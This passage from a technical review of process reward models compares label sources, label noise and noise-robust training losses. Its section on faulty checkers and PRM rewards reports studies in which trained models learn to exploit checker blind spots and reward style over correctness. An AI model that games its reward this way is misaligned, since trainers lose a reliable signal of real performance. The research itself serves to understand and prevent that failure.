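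Monte Carlo labels have a further advantage in this test, because a PRM trained on them learns to forecast whether the final answer will be correct, and best-of-n measures only whether it is. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the public PRMs they examined, including the one Wang and colleagues released, each give their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs behave partly like ORMs.

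The advantage is visible in how the choice of scoring rule changes the order of the two PRMs. The generators here are Qwen2.5-Math models of two sizes, and the figures are best-of-8 accuracies on the seven benchmarks:

| Generator | Rule | Math-Shepherd | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Last step | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| 7B | Product | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| 7B | Minimum | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| 72B | Last step | 69.3% | 68.6% |
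| 72B | Product | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| 72B | Minimum | 69.4% | 69.2% |

When candidates are ranked by the last step's score, the PRM trained on noisier labels does better than the one trained on cleaner labels with both generators. With the larger generator, it does better under every scoring rule. Adding more candidates doesn't separate the two PRMs. They score 54.9% and 55.2% on best-of-64, where a perfect chooser would beat the majority vote by 20 points.

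Finally, reranking has no cutoff, so it can't suffer from a badly placed one.

F1 is only loosely related to best-of-8 accuracy among other models in the same study. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, a public PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, has an F1 of 26.6 and the same best-of-8 accuracy, 64.9%, as the PRM trained on human labels. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model prompted to mark each step, has an F1 of 71.5 but reaches only 65.3% when it picks the solution with the highest share of steps it marked correct. A 72-billion-parameter ORM with an F1 of 38.9 reaches 68.9%, more than any 7-billion-parameter PRM in the study.

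Label quality can still matter for reranking. The filtered PRM beat all the others of its size, and Xie and colleagues saw best-of-8 accuracy rise from 71.5% to 75.9% as they cleaned the labels on a fixed set of 128,000 solutions. Best-of-8 accuracy can reflect a large improvement, but a tie is weak evidence that two PRMs check steps equally well.

### Cleaner labels against more errors

Label quality competes with the number of incorrect steps in a dataset. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* tested this on problems with images. Its training data has 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, labeled by Monte Carlo with 16 continuations per step. Only 3.57% of steps are labeled incorrect, and 7.67% of solutions contain both correct and incorrect steps.

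The researchers trained InternVL2.5-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, on different quarters of the data. The "mixed" quarter prioritizes solutions that have both correct and incorrect labels, then adds random ones to fill the remaining space. The "low-success" quarter takes the solutions whose steps have the lowest average success rates, so many of its steps were labeled correct because of one or two lucky continuations. The "reliable" quarter takes the solutions whose steps labeled correct have the highest success rates. The F1 scores here measure performance on individual steps in VisualProcessBench, so they aren't comparable with the ProcessBench figures.

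| Training data | Steps labeled incorrect | Average success rate per step | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 3.57% | 0.857 | 65.12 |
| Mixed quarter | 11.02% | 0.716 | 64.70 |
| Low-success quarter | 12.57% | 0.601 | 64.18 |
| Random quarter | 3.61% | 0.859 | 63.37 |
| Reliable quarter | Not reported | Not reported | 62.75 |

The low-success quarter almost certainly has the most missed errors, yet it beat the random quarter, presumably because it has three and a half times as many steps labeled incorrect. The reliable quarter, whose "correct" labels are the most trustworthy, came last. When errors are this rare, a PRM seems to benefit more from additional examples of them than it suffers from some extra label noise. The mixed quarter has nearly as many steps labeled incorrect as the low-success quarter and fewer doubtful labels, and it did slightly better than both the low-success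 and random quarters.

These gaps are small, though. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a random 15% of the data gave an F1 of 59.82 and a random 10% gave 61.99, so chance alone can apparently move a result by two points, which is as large as the range between the best and worst quarters. The order of the quarters is plausible, but one run per subset can't establish it.

A difference in F1 again did not show up in best-of-16 reranking. The PRM trained on a random quarter of the data had an F1 1.75 points lower than the one trained on all of it, but it chose answers equally well or better on three of four benchmarks.

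### Solutions that correct themselves

*Beyond the First Error* compared Monte Carlo labels with a judge's labels on solutions that often contain a mistake and its correction. The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long solutions of this kind, labeled nearly a million steps in both ways, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. The Monte Carlo labels came from eight continuations by the same model. The judge, apparently OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake and correct if it fixed the mistake or started a sound new approach.

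Each PRM then ranked candidate solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500 by the score it gave each solution's last step. The candidates came from either the Qwen model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same tuning.

| Candidates | Qwen, Monte Carlo | Qwen, judge | Llama, Monte Carlo | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.2% | 78.6% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| 16 | 75.8% | 77.6% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
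| 32 | 76.2% | 78.6% | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| 64 | 76.0% | 78.6% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

Reranking worked better with the judge's labels in every comparison, by 1.8 to 3.4 points on the Qwen solutions and by 7.8 to 9.4 on the Llama solutions. The larger gap on the Llama solutions may have two causes. First, the Llama model is much weaker, so its candidates probably disagree more often and the PRM's choice matters in more cases. Second, the Monte Carlo labels predict the success of the Qwen model, which wrote the continuations, and may be a poor guide to another model's solutions. When both models labeled the same 1,000 solutions by Monte Carlo, they gave only 79% of steps the same label, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

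Part of the judge's lead could come from its second rule, which allows correct labels after an error. When the researchers cut off each solution at its first error, the resulting PRM still scored 76.4% to 78.0% on MATH-500, one to two points above the Monte Carlo PRM, with fewer step labels. Most of the lead over Monte Carlo on the Qwen solutions therefore seems to come from better labels, though one point on MATH-500 is only five problems.

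The same study also trained PRMs on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and its results complicate the picture. These are the best-of-64 accuracies at two model sizes:

| Benchmark | 7B, PRM800K | 7B, Math-Shepherd | 14B, PRM800K | 14B, Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.4% | 44.1% | 50.2% | 45.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

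PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do better on every benchmark at 7 billion parameters, but those trained on human labels do better on every benchmark at 14 billion. The 7-billion result is unsurprising because those PRMs ranked solutions by the last step alone, the method that favors Monte Carlo labels. The study does not explain the reversal. A larger model may benefit more from accurate labels, or two single training runs may have happened to differ.

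The two 7-billion-parameter PRMs had the same step-level F1, 0.758. This score treats correct steps as the positive class, so a PRM can do fairly well by accepting nearly every step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 99.4% of correct steps, but 38.7% of the steps it accepted were wrong, which agrees with its leniency on ProcessBench. A step-level score can therefore hide the damage from wrong labels, as best-of-n can, if it treats correct steps rather than wrong ones as the positive class.

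### What else changes with the labels

The 28-point gap between Math-Shepherd and PRM800K can't all be the work of wrong labels, because the two datasets differ in nearly everything.

The sample counts aren't comparable. PRM800K has about 75,000 solutions, so the 264,000 samples the Qwen team counts in it must be units smaller than whole solutions. If anything, this makes the result for human labels more impressive. More data of the same kind can also help a good deal, so it's hard to say how the Monte Carlo PRMs would compare at equal size.

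The solutions also came from different models. An OpenAI model generated those in PRM800K, Qwen models generated those in the Qwen team's dataset, and Qwen and Llama models generated those in ProcessBench. The Qwen team's dataset should therefore have had an advantage on ProcessBench, but the PRM trained on it scored lower than the one trained on PRM800K. On best-of-8, the Monte Carlo PRM had a more specific advantage. It was trained to predict the success of the completers, and the 7-billion-parameter model that generated the candidate answers belongs to the same series.

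The annotators of ProcessBench and PRM800K also both looked for the first wrong step, so the benchmark's definition of correctness favors the PRM trained on human labels. *Beyond the First Error* uses a different definition, which accepts solutions that contain a mistake but fix it and end correctly. Wang and colleagues' PRM judged only 27% of those solutions to be correct, compared with 79% of error-free solutions. ProcessBench would count the corrected solutions as flawed, so the choice of definition strongly affects the PRM's measured accuracy.

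The balance of the labels may be the most important of these differences. About 27% of the step labels in PRM800K mark errors, compared with less than 4% in the multimodal data. If a PRM learns more from a dataset with many incorrect steps, the 56.5 is partly due to which solutions were chosen, not only to how carefully they were labeled.

A cleaner experiment would relabel the PRM800K solutions by Monte Carlo and with a judge, then train the same model on each of the three sets of labels. None of these studies did this. The closest comparison is between two PRMs trained on the same 860,000 solutions. Replacing Monte Carlo labels with a judge's raised the average F1 by 6.4 points, much less than 28, and lowered F1 by 13 points on the easiest problems.

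## Random mistakes compared with error types that labelers always miss

In theory, a PRM can learn to catch every error when its labelers miss a fifth of them at random, but if the missed fifth is all one type of error, it won't learn to catch that type. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same solutions, with the same number of wrong steps labeled correct each time. The mislabeled steps would be chosen at random in one run and would all contain the same type of error in the other. Nobody appears to have done this with a PRM. The injection experiment by Jia and colleagues comes closest, but they apparently chose the flawed solutions without regard to the type of error, so it covers only the random case.

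Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, describe a way to produce suitable data for this test. They start from a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, insert a chosen type of error at a chosen step, and recompute all the later steps from the corrupted one. They then verify that the altered step doesn't follow from the steps before it, so each flawed solution has one known error of a known type. Relabeling every error of one type as correct would simulate labelers who always miss that type, and relabeling the same number of wrong steps at random would provide a control. Chi and Wang instead used their data to train better PRMs, which improved best-of-8 reranking on logic problems and gave preliminary gains in mathematics.

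### Which errors PRMs miss

If labelers have blind spots, PRMs should miss some types of error much more than others. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the results and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

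The score for each kind of flaw combines two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps, and random guessing gets 50. The table gives separate averages for 14 open PRMs, seven open language models prompted to find errors, and four proprietary models prompted the same way.

| Flaw | People | Open PRMs | Prompted open models | Prompted proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 64.6 |
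| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 |
| Rule that holds only in other cases | 81.3 | 56.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 54.5 | 65.6 |
| Statement contrary to known facts | 84.8 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 |
| Wrong statement made with confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 58.2 | 70.7 |

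PRMs score close to chance on redundant steps and circular reasoning, and do best on confident false statements. The false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) probably belongs in the fourth row, because the same rule is true for sine. A ninth category contains only correct solutions that reach the answer by different methods, and PRMs average 95.3 on it.

Training labels may not have caused these gaps. Song and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the labels. The prompted open models, which work from a prompt instead of a scoring layer trained on step labels, also score near 50 on the first three flaws, so some flaws may be harder to detect.

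Redundancy is a special case because a redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained on PRM800K with neutral steps counted as correct should accept most redundant steps. Its low score on them reflects a different definition of a good step, but it is still some evidence that PRMs copy their labelers' consistent habits. The filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released beats the Math-Shepherd PRM by 20 to 31 points on the last five flaws in the table, but by only about 5 on redundancy and circularity. Cleaner labels wouldn't help much with flaws that the labeling rules allow. The two PRMs also have different base models, so their differences in score can't be attributed entirely to the labels.

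Many PRMs also tend to accept steps, whether correct or wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepts 95.5% of correct steps but catches only 21.2% of wrong ones, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepts 95.0% and catches 13.0%. A badly placed cutoff could produce this tendency even if the model had no blind spot for any type of error, and it would mostly affect errors that score just above the cutoff.

Across seven PRMs, *PRMBENCH* scores also had almost no relation to best-of-8 accuracy (Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05). The Math-Shepherd PRM scored 47.0 on the benchmark and the filtered PRM scored 65.5, but the Math-Shepherd PRM had slightly higher best-of-8 accuracy, at 74.3% against 73.4%.

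*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) also found uneven scores, in this case across patterns of reasoning such as decomposing a problem, and suggests that the way developers build training data may be responsible. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) added 50,000 automatically labeled samples from a weaker generator to a PRM's training data, which raised its overall *PRMBENCH* score from 65.0 to 67.7. The paper doesn't break that result down by error type, and the extra samples changed both the amount and the variety of the data, so it's unclear which raised the score.

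A stronger test would change the suspect labels and check whether the bias changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for preference models, which score whole responses by how much people would like them. It identified features in the training data that the models had come to reward, then added pairs in which the response with the feature was the rejected one. Retraining on these pairs reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%, so the training data was at least part of the cause. A similar experiment on step labels would take little effort.

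### Consistent errors in other fixed training data

A few researchers have compared random and patterned errors in fixed training data for models other than PRMs. Training on fixed data is closer to PRM training than reinforcement learning is.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a classifier to pick one of several named options for a short text, such as the department that should handle a ticket. They corrupted a share of its 2,818 training labels with either random or patterned noise. Random noise replaced the right option with any other option, and patterned noise always replaced it with the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused with it.

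| Labels corrupted | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, patterned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | Not tested |
| 20% | 3.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 40% | 8.7 points | Not tested |

At a 20% error rate, the patterned errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones, and nearly as much as random errors at 40%. Khan and Misri ran each condition only once, and they chose the confusable options using their test items, which may exaggerate the gap. They also can't tell whether the harm comes from the wrong labels agreeing with each other or from the options being similar.

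The patterned noise here is milder than a blind spot because each option still gets the right label 80% of the time. With unlimited data, a classifier that picks the most common label would fully overcome this noise. The result suggests that, at least on a small dataset, patterned errors can do more harm than random ones even when they would in theory be harmless with enough data.

A consistent false rule has a larger effect than random mistakes. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

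When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%. When every wrong solution to a type of problem followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, about what copying would give. In a separate experiment, however, the correct solution got 55.6% against one consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication. The three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution even when the errors were random. Consistent errors seem harder to filter out than random ones, but the difference is modest and depends on the model's size.

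As with the handwritten digits, the random errors here are spread over many wrong answers, which two-valued step labels don't allow.

Models can also learn less well from labels that contain their own mistakes than from labels that contain random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on increasingly long numbers, using the models' own answers as labels. The models tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of the labels for the longest numbers, but they did worse when trained on their own flawed answers than on randomly corrupted labels of about the same accuracy. A PRM may face the same problem if the model that labels its training data is closely related to it.

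The damage from wrong labels also depends on which labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained preference models on pairs of responses after swapping the labels on 30% of the pairs. In an 86-million-parameter model, swapping the pairs with the widest gap in reward reversed 23% of the model's preferences. Swapping the pairs with the narrowest gap reversed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% reversed by swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them. Human and Monte Carlo labeling errors on hard steps are probably more often like the narrow-gap swaps than the wide-gap ones.

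Some consistent errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded ratings stayed stable when raters' scores shifted systematically, but gradually got worse as random labels replaced real ones. The stability is expected, since shifting every rating by the same amount keeps their order. Such a shift corresponds to label noise that moves a PRM's cutoff without changing how it ranks steps.

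### Faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

The most careful comparison of random and systematic errors comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers to a problem, an automatic checker rewards the ones it accepts, and training makes similar answers more likely. Accepting a wrong answer is a missed error, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They added errors to the checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Random errors occurred with a fixed probability. Systematic ones occurred whenever the answer had some particular property. They then tested the models on 500 new problems with a perfect checker:

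| Errors in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic missed errors, four patterns | 0.6% to 69.2% | 2.0% to 54.3% |
| Systematic false alarms, two patterns | 85.1% to 85.2% | 84.6% to 93.0% |

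Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Every pattern of systematically missed errors lowered scores by at least 16 points, and one left both models far below the 20.6% and 16.2% they scored before training. Systematic false alarms did little harm, and for OLMo3-7B they did less harm than random ones.

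The damage from missed errors depended little on how often the checker was wrong at the start. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. The initial error rate fell, but the models ended up worse, probably because the checker now pushed them toward answers that were consistently too high or too low. Across their runs with about 60 different patterns, the damage depended more on how often the model already produced the pattern and whether answers with the pattern tended to be correct.

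The harm depended on how reliably a pattern earned a reward. When the most destructive pattern earned one only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but no longer collapsed. At 50%, the models hardly exploited it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Patterns that had only stalled learning also did less damage as they became less reliable. The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

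Errors that occur together aren't necessarily worse if they don't persist. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared four ways of flipping 10% of unit test results while models learned to write short programs. The table gives each model's best score during training, where the score is the average share of tests that a program passes.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
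| Nothing, clean tests | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all attempts at a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The models learned better when an error affected every attempt at a problem than when it affected single attempts. Training rewards each attempt relative to the others, so flipping all the attempts together reverses the comparison only one time in ten. Flipping single attempts corrupts the comparison more often. Most of these results come from one or two runs per setting, and the differences are small.

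The flips were redrawn every time the model saw a problem, so the next attempt usually corrected a flip's effect. The paper cautions that its noise doesn't model errors that labelers always miss.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested persistent mistakes by replacing the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had produced. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, averaged over five benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. When all the reference answers were wrong, the model received 149% more reward during training than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

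Using random numbers as reference answers did even more harm, leaving the model worse than before training. Each random reference answer is drawn once and then stays fixed, so the checker rejects the correct answer to that problem every time. By the definition used for step labels, this is a systematic false alarm on every problem, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that random flips are fairly harmless.

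The same researchers also checked 600 examples of translating questions into database queries and corrected human mistakes in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Such errors are probably a mixture of random slips and consistent misunderstandings.

In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, while missed errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or hardly at all. For example, faulty tests in one study raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

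The survey's distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, so the survey doesn't independently confirm it. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several important results rest on a single run. Random errors aren't always mild. In one of the studies, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, and in another, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped.

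### How far the analogy goes

The collapse in these experiments requires a feedback loop. As a model learns which wrong answers the checker accepts, it writes more of them, and the checker's error rate rises, in some runs to nearly 100%. PRM training has no such loop because the labels are fixed. A PRM can learn the labelers' blind spot, but if that blind spot covers 5% of steps at the start of training, it still covers 5% at the end.

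For PRMs too, the error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, and unreliable patterns do less harm, since neither finding depends on the loop. A checker that rewards a wrong pattern half the time still gives correct answers a higher reward on average. Similarly, a PRM can still tell a correct step from a type of error that labelers miss half the time, but not from one they always miss.

Systematic false alarms do little harm in reinforcement learning because a model can learn to write its correct answers in a form that the checker accepts. They do more harm to a PRM, which has to score whatever solution it gets and so keeps rejecting any kind of correct step that its labelers always rejected.

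Reranking brings back part of the loop because it selects whatever the PRM scores highly. Solutions with a blind-spot mistake do more harm as the sample grows if they score even slightly higher than correct ones, but not if they only tie. They could score higher if labelers randomly marked some correct steps as wrong but never marked the blind-spot mistake. The PRM might then score correct steps at 0.9 and the mistake at 1, so under the product rule a ten-step solution containing the mistake would beat a flawless one by 0.39 to 0.35. If 40% of a generator's solutions are correct, 10% contain only the blind-spot mistake and the PRM catches the errors in the other 50%, best-of-8 would pick a correct solution only 43% of the time, against about 80% with a tie. Best-of-64 would almost never pick one, because a sample that large nearly always includes the mistake. Nobody has measured this for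 PRMs with a known blind spot. However, Wu found that preference models trained on noisier labels gave higher and higher scores as n grew, even when half the labels were wrong and the chosen responses were no better than random picks.

When a PRM supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model being trained can learn to exploit the PRM's errors. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes several cases. In one, Agrawal and colleagues used a PRM to reward whole solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another, 43% of the reward that a model had gained from a PRM disappeared when its solutions were reworded, so much of the gain came from style.

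These cases show that models can exploit a PRM's weaknesses, but the survey doesn't trace those weaknesses to wrong step labels. A PRM trained on perfect labels could still learn to reward style if good style and correct steps were correlated in its training data.

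## Training losses and label corrections that reduce the damage

A developer with noisy step labels can change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm, or revise the labels. Research on noisy labels in general, most of it on image classification, has concentrated on the loss, but PRM researchers have mostly revised the labels and kept cross-entropy.

### Losses that tolerate random flips

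A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels add up to the same constant K at every score r:

$$L(r,1)+L(r,0)=K$$

The simplest symmetric loss is absolute error, the distance between the score and the label. At a score of 0.3, the loss is 0.7 if the label is 1 and 0.3 if the label is 0. These two losses add up to 1, as they do at every other score. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric because the sum of its two losses changes with the score. The sum is 1.39 at a score of 0.5 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0 or 1.

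Now suppose that each label flips with probability h, whatever the step. For a step with true label y, the average loss over the flips is

$$(1-h)\,L(r,y)+h\,L(r,1-y)=(1-h)\,L(r,y)+h\,[K-L(r,y)]=(1-2h)\,L(r,y)+hK$$

If h is below one half, the flips multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) traces this idea to Ghosh and colleagues (2015). The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it covers a PRM with frozen features and one small scoring layer, where random flips could in principle ruin training with cross-entropy.

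Labelers seldom mislabel wrong and correct steps at the same rate, though. If they mark a fraction a of wrong steps as correct and a fraction b of correct steps as wrong, the same algebra multiplies the loss on wrong steps by 1 − 2a and the loss on correct steps by 1 − 2b. A classifier that gets every step right still has the lowest loss, provided that both rates are below one half. If no such classifier exists, the unequal weights may change which model has the lowest loss. The strong completer in the earlier example missed 83% of errors, which makes 1 − 2a equal to −0.66, so a symmetric loss would reward the PRM for accepting wrong steps.

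Absolute error also discards information that cross-entropy keeps. If a kind of step is labeled "correct" with probability s and the model gives it a score of r, the average absolute error is s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r, or s + (1 − 2s)r. This is lowest at r = 0 when s is below one half and at r = 1 when s is above it, whereas average cross-entropy is lowest at r = s. With unlimited data, absolute error therefore leads to the same classifications as cross-entropy with a cutoff of 0.5, and moving the cutoff can't improve them. Any advantage would have to come from training on limited data, where a model trained with cross-entropy can memorize the wrong labels.

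### How hard one wrong label pulls

Suppose a PRM gives the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) a score of 0.05, but the training data labels it "correct". Training adjusts the PRM's raw output, the unbounded number that a final function converts to a score between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability the PRM gives to the training label, here 0.05. Cross-entropy pulls the raw output toward the label with strength 1 − p = 0.95. Absolute error pulls with strength p(1 − p) = 0.0475, a twentieth as much.

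Two popular losses lie in between. Generalized cross-entropy has a setting q between 0 and 1:

$$L_q=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Generalized cross-entropy equals absolute error at q = 1 and approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0. Its pull on the logit is p^q(1 − p), where p is the score the model gives the label. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropy and a reversed version in which the label and the score trade places. Despite its name, it isn't symmetric. The reversed version contains the logarithm of 0, which has to be replaced with a finite value. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) uses −4, the value from the original symmetric cross-entropy paper. With two labels, this makes the reversed term four times the absolute error.

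The table shows these pulls on the false identity at a score of 0.05, for one wrong label ("correct") and one right label ("incorrect"). The last column shows how many right labels are needed to cancel the wrong one.

| Loss | Pull of the wrong label | Pull of a right label | Right labels to cancel one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 4.4 |
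| Symmetric cross-entropy, weights 0.1 and 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Absolute error | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1 |
| Unhinged loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The unhinged loss in the last row is linear in the raw output, so its gradient has the same size at every score. It is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaled versions. It is robust because it keeps pushing on examples that the model already gets right, whereas absolute error is robust because it shrinks the gradient on examples whose labels contradict the model's prediction. The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so training needs some other constraint to keep the raw outputs from growing indefinitely.

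Absolute error also pulls weakly when the label is right and the PRM is wrong. If the PRM gives a difficult but correct step a score of 0.05, the pull is only 0.048, because a mislabeled step and a step the model has yet to learn can produce the same loss. According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, networks trained with absolute error resist noise but learn slowly and tend to underfit, while cross-entropy eventually fits the noise but often does better on clean data. Generalized cross-entropy uses q to balance these two problems. Symmetric cross-entropy keeps a separate cross-entropy term, so there is always some pull when the model confidently disagrees with a label.

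### Correcting the loss with known noise rates

The corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues leaves the pull of some wrong labels unchanged and compensates by changing the pull of other labels. Suppose labelers miss 30% of errors and raise no false alarms, and the model gives the false identity a score of 0.05. The label "correct" still pulls the score up with a strength of 0.95, but the label "incorrect" now pulls it down with a strength of 0.479 instead of 0.05. Over many appearances of the identity, the average pull is 0.7 × 0.479 − 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.05 downward, the same as with clean labels. Without the correction, the average pull would be 0.25 upward, toward the score of 0.3 that cross-entropy learns from these labels.

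That correction uses a single pair of noise rates for the whole dataset. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for reward models trained on human feedback, estimates a separate pair for each example using a few clean labels. If the estimates are right, its corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. Separate rates address the main weakness of a single pair, since labelers can miss one type of error far more often than another.

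But the correction divides by one minus the sum of the two rates. For an error type that labelers miss 60% of the time, again without false alarms, the divisor is 0.4. At a score of 0.05, the label "incorrect" then pulls the score down with a strength of 1.55, while the label "correct" still pulls it up with a strength of 0.95. The average pull is right, but the 40% of labels that are right weigh so much that training becomes noisier. For a type that labelers always miss, the divisor is 0. Knowing the exact noise rate doesn't help, because the labels would look the same whether the step was right or wrong.

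### No direct tests on PRMs

Nobody appears to have trained a PRM with a symmetric loss, generalized cross-entropy or symmetric cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues mention "noise-robust objectives" in a diagram of their method, but they train with ordinary cross-entropy and deal with noise by changing the labels.

The closest test is on preference models, which train on pairs of responses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that symmetric losses for these models tolerate unequal error rates as well as equal ones. Because "A is better than B" means the same as "B is better than A" with the label reversed, swapping the responses and reversing the label in a random half of the pairs turns two unequal error rates into one average rate. In the paper's example, labelers are always right about 80% of the pairs and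 right half the time about the other 20%, which is equivalent to flipping 10% of all labels.

Given enough data, a symmetric loss provably ranks responses in the true order even when the preference labels are noisy. It has been tested on handwritten digits and on training language models with noisy preferences. The proof relies on swapping the two responses in a pair, and a single step has no second response to swap with. Missed errors and false alarms in step labels therefore keep their separate rates, so the guarantee for preference models doesn't carry over.

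A test on PRMs would only require training with a different loss on one of the public Monte Carlo datasets. A clean comparison would tune the score cutoff separately for each loss, since the losses produce different score distributions.

### Softening the labels before the marked error

Ding and colleagues base their remedy, SCAN, on the finding that hard Monte Carlo labels usually mark the first error too late on problems that the completer can solve. If so, the labels just before the marked error are the most likely to be wrong. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* makes the related point that steps labeled correct because of a few lucky continuations act like steps with flipped labels.

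SCAN has a 1.5-billion-parameter model write 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH training set to estimate its solve rate. It keeps the problems with a high solve rate. Solutions that reach the right answer go into the training data as error-free, without step labeling. For solutions with a wrong answer, Monte Carlo labeling runs eight continuations from each step and stops at the first step from which all eight fail. All eight seldom fail from a correct step because the model usually solves the selected problems. If continuations from correct steps succeed 75% of the time, all eight fail only about once in 65,000 cases.

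The method then softens some labels. Let c_t be the share of successful continuations from step t, S the solve rate and e the marked step. The label for step t, up to the marked step, is

$$\hat{y}_t=\begin{cases}\min(c_t/S,\ 1) & \text{if } e-t\le 2\\ 1 & \text{if } e-t>2\end{cases}$$

In the cosine example, six of eight continuations from step 2 succeed, but only one of eight succeeds from step 3, which contains the false identity. Suppose step 4 is the first step from which all eight fail, and the completer solves the whole problem 75% of the time. Hard labels would then mark the first error at step 4, one step late, and train the PRM to accept the false identity. SCAN labels step 1 as 1, step 2 as 0.75/0.75 = 1, and step 3 as 0.125/0.75 = 0.17, which is well below the usual cutoff.

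Dividing the fraction of continuations that succeed from a step by the completer's solve rate on the problem keeps a correct step from looking doubtful just because the problem is hard for the completer. It also makes labels from completers of different strength more comparable. However, a correct step from which every continuation failed still gets a label of 0, and a wrong step can look good. If the completer solves a problem half the time and recovers from a mistake 40% of the time, the mistake gets a label of 0.8. Both errors are more serious on hard problems, so how well the division works depends on which problems are selected.

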